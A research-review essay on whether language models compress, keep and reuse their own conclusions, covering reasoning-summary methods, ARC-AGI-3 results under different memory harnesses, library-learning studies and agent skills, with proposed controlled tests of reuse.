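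A programming example contains a clearer reusable result. Several people play games in which the winner gains a point and the loser loses one, and the program has to find the last person's score from the others. The first summary records that the total always remains zero, so the last score is minus the sum of the others. In the next block, the model uses this to get 2 from the scores 1, −2 and −1, and −150 from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. It then writes a program that does the same for any input. The model therefore used the formula on several sets of numbers after the argument that produced it was deleted. But the formula is easy to derive again, and all these uses belong to one task.

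The general result was already in the block before the summary recorded it. During data preparation, the team told the summariser to extract what was there and not to derive new values, correct mistakes or solve the problem again. This was a sensible restriction, because the summariser might otherwise have added ideas that weren't in the original model's reasoning. But the trained models learned from summaries written under that restriction. Suppose a block follows a table of letters for 500 moves without noting that the moves repeat every six. An extractive summary should record that the solver has reached C, but it shouldn't mention the cycle, because identifying it would be new reasoning, even though knowing the cycle would save far more work.

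MEMENTO is therefore strong evidence that models can learn to segment their reasoning and compress finished blocks into records that usually let them continue. Some of these records contain general results, but the training doesn't specifically teach a model to generalize a particular result, and the experiments don't test whether a conclusion helps with a later problem.

A substitution test could help show whether the model relies on its written summary, even within one problem. In the arithmetic sequence problem, an experimenter could delete the first block and change the recorded differences from 1, 2, 5 and 10 to 1, 2 and 5. If the model relied on the summary, it would omit the sequence whose tenth term is 94 and answer 84 instead of 178. The experimenter would have to recompute the cached states after the change, because the old ones might still contain the correct list. The model might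 also rederive the list from the question, which remains in the context, as it did in the original trace. A fair test would therefore need a problem in which rederiving the conclusion takes much longer than using it.

### Pruning attempts and restoring details

Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, use a simpler method. They split chains of thought wherever the solver wrote something like "Wait" or "Hmm", and had a larger model state each piece's main conclusion in a sentence or two. The resulting text alternates between attempts and outcomes. After training, the software can delete each attempt, successful or not, once its outcome is complete.

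Deleting the attempts reduced memory use by 85% on average and performance on mathematical tasks by 8.67%. As in MEMENTO, the outcomes keep cached states that the model computed while the attempts were still in its context, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the written conclusions. Sarwar and colleagues also found that, when nothing was deleted, models trained on this format did up to 8.08% better than models trained on the original chains. Separating conclusions from working may help a model find what matters, but some of the gain may be due to the text of the outcomes, which came from a much larger model.

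Deleting details is risky when nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. *LightThinker++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing each completed step as both the full working and a written summary. The model normally works from the summary, but it can issue commands to expand a step when it needs the details and to switch back to the summary afterwards. According to the paper, an earlier version, which compressed each step into the hidden states of a few special tokens, could permanently lose information that complex problems required.

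Zhu and colleagues report that settings favouring speed cut peak token use by 69.9% at about the same accuracy, while settings favouring accuracy cut it by 45.0% and raised accuracy by an average of 2.42%. In long search tasks, the ordinary agent's context grew to 100,000 tokens within 60 rounds, while LightThinker++ stayed between 30,000 and 40,000 even after 80 rounds. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) proposes a related method that combines PENCIL's deletion rule with a memory outside the context.

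These systems are no longer strict erasure tests, because the model can still retrieve the deleted detail. But each request for the full working is a sign that the summary was insufficient. An experimenter could count these requests and block them in some runs. If accuracy fell only on problems where the model would otherwise have expanded a step, then the summaries were adequate for the other problems, and the model could detect when they weren't.

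## What ARC-AGI-3 shows about forming rules and keeping context

Unlike the problems in the experiments with deleted working, the 135 small video games in ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, come without a stated goal. A player has to discover what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning, and then apply this over several levels. ARC Prize and OpenAI have also run the same models on these games with different limits on what a model keeps from one move to the next. The results are therefore evidence about both whether models form rules and how well they keep them.

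### The games and the scoring

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses a key, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels combine several mechanics, so the player still needs what it learned at the start.

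Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the rest unpublished, including a semi-private set of 55 harder games. It tests commercial models on this set and takes official scores from it.

The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (h / a)²

where h is a typical number of actions for people who completed the level and a is the number the model took. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1%. Beating people earns a small bonus, and the test stops a model that reaches five times the human number. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights from 1 to 5, so a model that completes only the first can get at most 1/15, or 6.7%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes without lowering its score.

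This scoring favours a player who finds a rule and keeps it. If people need 20 actions on each level of a five-level game, a player who takes 40 on the first level while learning the controls, then 20 on each later level, scores 95%. A player who has to rediscover the controls on every level, and takes 40 actions each time, scores 25%.

A rule from one game should help much less with another. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This test applies the principle of minimum description length.

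A score doesn't show why a model did well or badly. A model that fails may have found no rule, found a wrong one, forgotten the right one or pursued the wrong goal. A model that succeeds may have worked out the rule during play, or learned a rule much like it from similar games in training.

### What went wrong in 160 replays

Recordings of the games help to separate these causes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, covers 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The recordings come from the public games. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

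In the most common failure, the model noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a rule for the game. In a game called cd82, the player has to reproduce a target pattern by pointing a bucket in the right direction and then dipping it in paint. Opus 4.7 had found by step 4 that one control rotated the bucket, and by step 6 that another poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two facts into a method, and scored 0%. A sceptic would expect this from a model that handles each step separately.

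Other runs fit the sceptic's account less well. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level could be completed despite this error. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but the model kept trying to click on each target to fill it. The model did more than segment the problem, because it formed a short general conclusion, though a false one, and carried it over to a new level.

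Both models also interpreted unfamiliar games as versions of ones they knew, such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against bricks. In the game ar25, where objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept considering other games instead of making a plan. ARC Prize concludes that Opus 4.7 had "the wrong compression" and that GPT-5.5 failed to compress.

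These findings are suggestive but informal. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings. ARC Prize doesn't report how many failures of each type there were. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the default set-up, so the analysis used runs in a different mode that asked for more explicit descriptions. GPT-5.5 may also have failed to settle on a theory partly because the software didn't give it access to its earlier reasoning.

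Later models found some of the rules faster. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had worked out the reflection in ar25 by the fifth frame, when it saw one object move three columns left as another moved three columns right. The mirror line was column 31, so the rule is

x′ = 62 − x

where x is the column of one object and x′ the column of its partner. An object in column 28 has a partner in column 34. Opus 4.8 still committed itself to a wrong intermediate goal, and scored only 1.5% on the benchmark. Knowing how a game works is evidently not enough if a model misjudges what it has to achieve.

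Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebra and wrote reflection equations itself, behaviour that ARC Prize hadn't seen before. But the article also notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, give this some support, because Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results can't show what Anthropic trained on, but they are a reason not to assume that a model invented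 every rule it wrote down.

### What happened when GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued in July 2026 that ARC Prize's official harness had caused much of its models' trouble on the benchmark. The models reason privately before they reply, and the paper explains that the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. A model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them. Once the context exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest messages.

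Under that limit, the context holds at most 42 frames, even at one character per cell, because each frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. In one replay, Opus 4.7 discovered an important mechanic at step 227. By that step, a model under this limit would no longer have most of the earlier frames in its context, so it would depend on what it had written down.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol again with two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it compacted old messages instead of removing them. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average person in ARC Prize's tests would have scored 48%.

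Many reports compare Sol's 38.3% on the public games with its 7.8% on the semi-private games. This makes the improvement look almost fivefold, but on the public games it was a little less than threefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* similarly compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's article doesn't give a semi-private score for Sol with the new settings.

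The comparison also can't show which setting mattered more, because OpenAI published only the combined result. OpenAI observed that when Sol kept its reasoning, it spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Compaction then improved the score further with fewer tokens. OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, so some of the improvement may come from testing Sol under familiar conditions.

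The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. ARC Prize has since begun to publish results for both kinds of set-up that OpenAI compared.

### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) provides the clearest comparison, reporting the model's results in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. For each reasoning level, the table shows the scores on the semi-private games, the gap between them in percentage points, and the cost of each run to the nearest $100.

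| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
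| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra's two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings. At equal effort, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. Astra also did far better under both harnesses than earlier models did under the standard one. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%.

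The Standard harness comes close to an erasure test because it removes the model's private reasoning after each move, leaving it to continue from the visible record and its own notes. Astra's notes were good enough for it to play much of the benchmark well, but it did considerably better when it could keep more information. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing the reasoning, because the adapter also changes how the model handles old conversation.

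More reasoning helped a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter. Every adapter run cost less than the Standard run at the same setting. In the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost the least. A model that reasons more before each move may finish a game in fewer moves, whereas if a model gets stuck, each further attempt adds to the cost.

Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A possible reason is that with reasoning switched off, a model has to do any working in its visible reply, which it can keep. At low effort, it may do a little working in private and then lose it. This is a guess, because the table gives only one score per setting and no estimate of chance variation.

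### Astra's shorthand

ARC Prize also examined what Astra wrote down. Other models had kept similar notes, but Astra's were unusually precise and dense. It described each game in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should follow in what order. In a game called s5i5, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Another note from the same game lists its controls:

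9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)

Each entry gives an operation and the cell to click on to perform it.

These notes differ in how long they stay useful. The plan is useful only until the model has carried it out. In another game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which is a running record of the player's state. Apart from the turn number, this takes about 15 bits: 12 for the position, one for whether the player is carrying something and two for the direction. A full frame takes 16,384 bits, at four bits per cell. The note leaves out walls and other objects, but the model can see those in the current frame. The list of controls is closer to a reusable result, because the model can use it in every plan as long as the controls stay in place.

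ARC Prize says that Astra also represented the games' mechanics as logical rules, though the notes it quotes are mostly positions, plans and controls. Astra's play is better evidence for the claim than its notes are. In the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A player that tried moves at random and kept whatever worked would usually need far more actions, so Astra must have worked out or recognised enough of each game to plan ahead.

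### Rules written as programs

Some harnesses let a model write and run code, so it can test a guessed rule by writing it as a program. ARC Prize tried Astra in one such harness, PRO-LONG. For a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added another for combat when guards appeared, then one for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. It kept extending earlier results instead of starting again.

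Other harnesses tell the model to do this. In Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, an agent writes a Python model of the game, checks it against everything it has observed, simplifies the code and plans with the result. The simplification is a rough substitute for minimising description length. Nvidia's *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) asks for two functions:

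encode(grid) → z

predict(z, action) → z′

Here z holds the few facts that matter in the game, and z′ is the predicted result of an action. If the prediction is wrong, the agent revises the program. The design resembles LeCun's encoder and predictor, except that a language model writes both parts as code.

With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the 25 public games, and GPT-5.5, which ARC Prize had described as failing to compress, scored 50.2%. GPT-5.5 could evidently build useful models of many games when the harness included instructions to do so and a way to test them. This is evidence against the claim that such models cannot abstract, but they may still often fail to do so unprompted.

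Near-perfect results on the public games need more caution because anyone can study those games in advance. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5 with code tools and a searchable record of the game. The score covers 25 games, the size of the public set, so the company's comparison with Opus 5's official 30.16% mixes games of different difficulty. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that notes from GPT-5.6 raised a Gemini Flash model's score on the public games from 37.33% to 96.42%. Such notes could contain solutions to the same games on which the smaller model is then tested.

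ARC Prize has released a harness that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public games without forming any rule. Another harness, made by hand, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Memory and code tools alone don't guarantee a high score. A May 2026 harness on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had both and scored only 5.2% on the public set.

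### Three explanations for the gap

Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so the difference must come from what it could keep and in what form. Astra may have left details out of its notes that it needed for later moves. Or the preserved reasoning may have contained something more useful than the same conclusions in words, even if the notes were adequate as text. A third possibility is that the notes were enough in principle, but Astra had to work out their consequences again before every move.

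The token counts support this last explanation. Across 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter, so working from notes took more tokens even when the notes were good enough to finish a game. But reasoning doesn't count as an action, so repeating it shouldn't lower the score unless the model stops too early or reaches different conclusions on different moves. Greater effort should help with both problems, and the Standard score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. The remaining 36-point gap suggests that repeated work isn't the whole explanation.

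The runs with reasoning switched off suggest that preserved reasoning doesn't explain all of the improvement. If that setting leaves no private reasoning to preserve, the difference between 35.2% and 96.7% must come from how the visible conversation was handled. Compaction may have kept earlier discoveries that the Standard harness had removed and that Astra hadn't put in its notes. However, ARC Prize doesn't say whether the setting eliminates every form of hidden state.

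A first experiment would test the two features separately. One set of runs would retain reasoning but remove old messages, and another would discard reasoning but compact the conversation. To find out whether written text is enough to continue from, an experimenter could stop a successful adapter run at the end of a level and continue it in three copies. One would keep the full reasoning state, another only a detailed plain-text summary that the model wrote with all its work in view, and the third only the kind of notes the model writes in the Standard harness.

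If the copy with the detailed summary did as well as the one with the full state, and both beat the copy with the usual notes, the notes must have left something out. If only the full state helped, the reasoning itself would matter, much as MEMENTO lost accuracy when its cached states were rebuilt from the words of the summaries. If all three played equally well but the two copies working from text used many more tokens, the main problem would be the extra tokens needed to work things out again.

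The replays could provide a further check. A model that has lost a fact about the game has to use actions to press buttons again and see what they do. If it has lost only the reasoning built on that fact, it can repeat the reasoning using tokens but no actions. As with MEMENTO, a fair comparison would also need a model trained to continue from plain text.

### Compaction outside the games

Compaction barely lowered Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which was at least 96.7% at every setting in the adapter. These games are a favourable case because a short record can hold nearly everything a player needs. As ARC Prize points out, their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. OpenAI acknowledges that in software work, each compaction can leave out why an attempted repair failed or how a component behaves. If the agent then summarises that summary, the missing details won't reappear.

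OpenAI has therefore added another method to Codex for Astra. The model can keep notes from one context window to the next without repeatedly compressing them into a single summary, and it can search earlier windows for requirements or test results that the notes don't mention. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. Like LightThinker++, it reduces the harm from a poor summary by keeping the detail available. The notes can then leave out facts the agent may need, as long as they give it some reason to search for them.

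## Whether conclusions are reused on later problems

Notes that help an agent play one game may be useless in the next. Reuse on a different problem is therefore the strictest test of abstraction, because a running state can't pass it, however well it records the earlier work. Researchers who build programs that write other programs have studied this kind of reuse for years under the name "library learning."

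### How a system builds a library

A library-learning system starts with a list of tasks and a small programming language. It then repeats four steps.

1. It searches for a program that solves each task, using the commands it has.
2. It compares the solutions and looks for fragments that recur.
3. It gives a name to a fragment that would shorten the solutions enough, and adds it to the language as a new command.
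4. It tackles later tasks with the larger vocabulary.

Suppose the language has ten commands and solving a task takes a six-command program. There are a million programs of that length. If the solution is the same three-command fragment twice, and the library already contains that fragment, the system needs only two commands from a vocabulary of eleven, and there are 121 such programs. But if later solutions don't contain the fragment, storing it makes each search harder, because the extra command raises the number of six-command programs to about 1.77 million.

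DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, alternated between two phases. A neural network guided the search for programs in the "wake" phase, and the system compressed recurring program fragments into its library in the "sleep" phase, according to *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025). People supplied the tasks and the starting language, but DreamCoder formed the new commands itself. Reuse is easy to see in such a system because a later program that uses a library command contains its name. DreamCoder wasn't a language model, however, so its success doesn't show that language models can do the same.

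### What people choose to save

Hernandez Cano and colleagues studied what people save for tasks they haven't seen yet. They asked 60 participants to rebuild black-and-white patterns on a 10 by 10 grid, using a few basic shapes and seven operations, such as adding, subtracting, inverting and reflecting. Participants could save any intermediate pattern as a helper and use it in later trials.

Half the participants built 14 patterns, each of which extended an earlier one, so finished patterns made good helpers. The other half built 16 patterns in groups of four. Behind each group was a hidden pattern h, which the team combined with basic shapes x in four ways:

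h + x, h − x, h ∩ x, (not h) + x

The sign ∩ means the overlap of the two. Every pattern in a group was at least as quick to build from h as from another member of the group. Someone who saved h therefore had a shortcut to the rest of the group, which saving only finished patterns did little to provide.

People rebuilt 92% of the patterns in the first experiment and 82% in the second, and 58 of the 60 saved at least one helper. They took an average of 3.9 steps per pattern in the first experiment, compared with 8.6 for programs without helpers. In the second, they took 4.5 steps, compared with 9.6. The number of steps stayed roughly constant even as the patterns became more complex, so people were reusing the helpers they had saved.

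The team compared people with six models, two of which used GPT-5.2 to write Python programs, with up to five rounds of correction per pattern.

| Model | What it saves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No library | Nothing | Ran out of computation on pattern 7 of the first experiment and pattern 9 of the second |
| Greedy | Each finished pattern | Failed from pattern 9 of the second experiment |
| Probabilistic | Random steps from each solution | Failed on the last four patterns of the first experiment |
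| Retrospective | The parts that most shorten past solutions, as in DreamCoder | Completed both |
| GPT-5.2 | Functions it chooses to write | Completed both |
| GPT-5.2 with history | The same, with all earlier tasks and solutions in view | Completed both |

The team calculated how much the helpers saved by people and by the three models that finished would shorten the solutions to all the tasks, including those still to come. In the first experiment, where each task extends an earlier one, people and the retrospective model both came close to the best possible helpers. In the second, where the shared part is hidden, people still came close, but the retrospective model fell behind. Both GPT-5.2 models chose worse helpers than people in both experiments.

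None of the six models predicts future tasks, so the team could only conclude by elimination that people choose helpers with future tasks in mind. People might instead prefer certain shapes, and none of the models includes such a preference. The team also pooled the helpers that participants created most often, which filters out individual mistakes, so a typical participant's library was probably worse than the pooled one.

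GPT-5.2's poor choice of helpers is weak evidence that it can't form good ones. It ran with little reasoning, and it could write a program for each pattern from scratch. Working without a helper only meant writing a few more tokens, so it had less reason to save helpers than a person, who has to carry out every extra operation by hand.

### Libraries that language models hardly used

By 2024, researchers had built several systems in which language models create their own libraries, and reported that this raised accuracy. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked whether two of these systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, used what they stored. LEGO-Prover collects lemmas as it writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. TroVE collects Python functions as it answers competition questions from the MATH dataset.

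Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted a lemma as reused n times if it appeared in n + 1 solutions. They searched first for its exact text and then, more loosely, for its name alone. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to its final solutions. Only one lemma was reused word for word, and only once. Six were reused by name, each once. TroVE ended with 15 functions and reused two of them, three times in total, on 3,201 questions. One tested whether a number is prime and the other whether it is a perfect square.

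The team then prevented reuse altogether. LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer of 12 problems when it had a separate memory for each. With the same 15 attempts per question, TroVE did better without its library on three of the four subjects tested, significantly so on two.

A search for exact text misses a lemma that the model has adapted to a new problem. The MATH questions may also offer few chances for reuse, since they are varied and standard Python libraries already contain much of what the questions share. All the models are old by now. The LEGO-Prover counts come from GPT-3.5, the test with separate memories used GPT-4o mini, and TroVE ran on a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama.

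A follow-up paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), looked for adapted lemmas in LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini. It measured the share of a lemma's words that also appear in a proof in the same order, so a lemma with eight of its ten words in the proof scores 80%. Lemmas that the model had received in its prompt resembled at least one of its proofs more closely than lemmas it had written but not received, so it had evidently borrowed from them. But the difference disappeared when the team counted only lemmas that resembled two proofs, so the model seems to have used a lemma for one problem and not again.

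The follow-up also explains why LEGO-Prover seemed to work. Each attempt costs about six times as much as one by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that turns a written proof directly into Isabelle code. With o3-mini, it costs 14 times as much. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
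| GPT-4o mini | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover's advantage came from the extra computation. A library also has less time to become useful on a smaller budget, so the team ran the simpler method for longer. The simpler method again did about as well as LEGO-Prover or better, although the team couldn't afford a full comparison with o3-mini. The rows aren't comparable with one another because the two more expensive models attempted only a fifth and a tenth of the problems.

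TroVE's advantage shrank in the same way. Its developers had reported 20% accuracy on MATH, compared with 12% without a library. When Sesterhenn and colleagues allowed 15 attempts per question in both conditions, accuracy was 24% without the library and 25% with a corrected version of TroVE, a difference that could be due to chance. Berlot-Attwell worked on this study too, so it isn't a fully independent check.

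### Strategies stored as text

Many newer systems store advice in words instead of exact lemmas or code. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, divide the memories of AI agents into three stages. An agent may keep a record of each attempt, correct and condense single attempts, or extract rules from many similar attempts. They call the last stage "experience" and require that

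|K| ≪ Σ |τ|

where |K| is the length of the rules and the sum is the total length of the attempts τ behind them. This follows the principle of minimum description length, but a short rule can still be useless. The survey also cites evidence that a memory that grows without limit can harm an agent, because errors in old entries spread to new work.

Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, tested such rules on problems other than those they came from. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 60 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023, criticised its own solutions, and wrote 1,457 short named instructions called behaviours. For each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025, software then put the 40 most similar behaviours into the prompt. In this experiment and a similar one on MATH, models used up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens, with about the same accuracy or better.

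That figure covers only the tokens the model writes when it answers. The behaviours also make the prompt longer, although input tokens cost less than output tokens, and building the handbook takes tokens too. The model attempted each of the 60 problems 16 times with a limit of 16,384 tokens, so the solutions alone could have taken up to 15.7 million tokens. If the handbook saved 4,000 tokens per answer, it would take about 3,900 answers to save that many.

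It is also doubtful that the model learned the behaviours from its earlier work. They include the inclusion–exclusion principle, a standard way to avoid counting things twice, and the rule that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. A model of this size must have known both from its training. The prompt even asked for behaviours that a solution should have used but hadn't. The handbook may therefore work mainly by reminding the model of what it already knows. Comparing it with an equally long handbook that the same model wrote from a list of topics, without solving any problems first, would show how much the earlier work contributed.

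The paper's other results are less direct evidence of reuse across problems. In one experiment, behaviours raised accuracy by up to 10% over having the model revise its own answer, but those behaviours came from earlier attempts at the same question. In another, four models trained on solutions written with the help of behaviours did better on AIME than models trained on ordinary solutions, with no handbook in the prompt. These four models may have learned reusable methods, or only a better way to set out their reasoning.

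In *ArcMemo*, Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) tried to make stored lessons easier to recombine. Suppose the rule in one ARC puzzle is "if an object is red and touches the edge, move it", and the rule in another is "if an object is hollow, fill it". A later puzzle might require filling objects that touch the edge. Neither rule fits that puzzle well, but separate entries for "touches the edge" and "fill" can be combined. One version of ArcMemo writes its entries like functions with parameters. Its entry for sorting objects, for example, has a parameter for what to sort them by.

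This memory raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 from 55.17 to 59.33. Ho and colleagues report that only memory with abstract entries beat the system without memory at every amount of computation they tested. Some of the gain appeared on a second pass through the puzzles, after the system had updated its memory. Because the system is meant to store lessons only from successful attempts, a puzzle first solved on the second pass probably benefited from lessons from other puzzles. But the system needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. ARC provides worked examples for checking this, while many real tasks offer no such check.

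*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses "abstraction" more narrowly, to mean a short hint that one model writes after reading a problem and another model uses to solve it. Training rewards the first model when its hints make the second more accurate without giving away the answer. Each hint is written for the current problem, so the method doesn't test reuse on later ones. On AIME 2025, the paper compared 256 solutions without hints to 16 hints with 16 solutions each for each problem. At least one solution was correct for 65% of the problems without hints and 71% with them, though the two sets of solutions came from differently trained models. A judge model also found that solutions followed the hint the solver had received more often than one it hadn't, which suggests that the solver uses its hints.

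### Conclusions from people and from the model

Some coding agents now load "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for a type of task. People write some skills and models write others, so researchers can test a model's ability to use a general conclusion separately from its ability to form one.

*SkillsBench* (2026) also ran an erasure test, in which an agent wrote skills in one session and a fresh agent received them in another, without any of the first agent's reasoning. In the three set-ups tested, skills written by people raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points compared with no skills, while skills written by the agents lowered it by 8 to 12 points. The agents could evidently use general instructions well, but they were bad at writing them.

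Agents don't necessarily benefit from the skills they load. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a set of investment tasks, agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of runs, excluding the model Phi-4. The skills rarely improved accuracy, and they added to the cost.

Other 2026 systems do better. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the agent did better with its own skills than with none, but better still with skills written by people. *SkillOS* (2026) trained a small model by reinforcement learning to maintain a collection of skills for other models. The collection improved their results and cut two to three steps from their work on household tasks in a text-based simulation. *Skill∞* (2026) repeatedly revises skills and reports a success rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for skills written by people, 45.5% for no skills, and 42.9% for skills the model wrote without this process. Models can therefore write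 useful instructions when a system trains them to, or tests and revises what they write. But *Skill∞* describes its improved skills as specific to each task, so their success doesn't show that they would help with a different one.

### What a sound test of reuse needs

None of these studies combines all the controls that would show a model reusing its own conclusions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend testing with artificial tasks built from a known library, and the patterns with a hidden part h would suit this well. If an experimenter generated each h at random, the model couldn't know it from training. The model could build the first two patterns of each group and save helpers, and a new session could then attempt later patterns with one of the following:

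| What the new session receives | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The model's own helpers | The effect to explain |
| No helpers, but extra tokens equal to the cost of making and reading them | Whether more computation would do as well |
| The same number of helpers from unrelated patterns | Whether any set of examples would help |
| The model's own helpers with their cells scrambled | Whether the content of the helpers matters |
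| The true hidden patterns | Whether the model can use a good library when it has one |

The later patterns should share h with the earlier ones without looking like them. Word problems show why. If 12 people all shake hands with one another, there are 66 handshakes, and if 12 teams all play one another once, there are 66 matches. These problems have the same structure but share few words. If 12 people sit at a round table and shake hands only with their neighbours, the wording is close to the first problem but the answer is 12. A model that has found the general result should benefit from it in the league problem and not apply it to the round-table problem.

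The experimenter also has to count how often a helper is used, and loading it shouldn't count as a use. A better measure is the number of correct programs that call the helper and would be longer or fail without it. A helper that is useful in one later pattern shows transfer, but it is worth keeping only if it saves more work over all its uses than it took to make.

Comparing the first condition with the last would separate the ability to form abstractions from the ability to use them, which accuracy alone does not distinguish. If a model did well with the true hidden patterns and badly with its own helpers, it could use abstractions but had trouble forming them. If it did badly with both, the comparison would not show whether its own helpers were good, because even a perfect library hadn't helped it.
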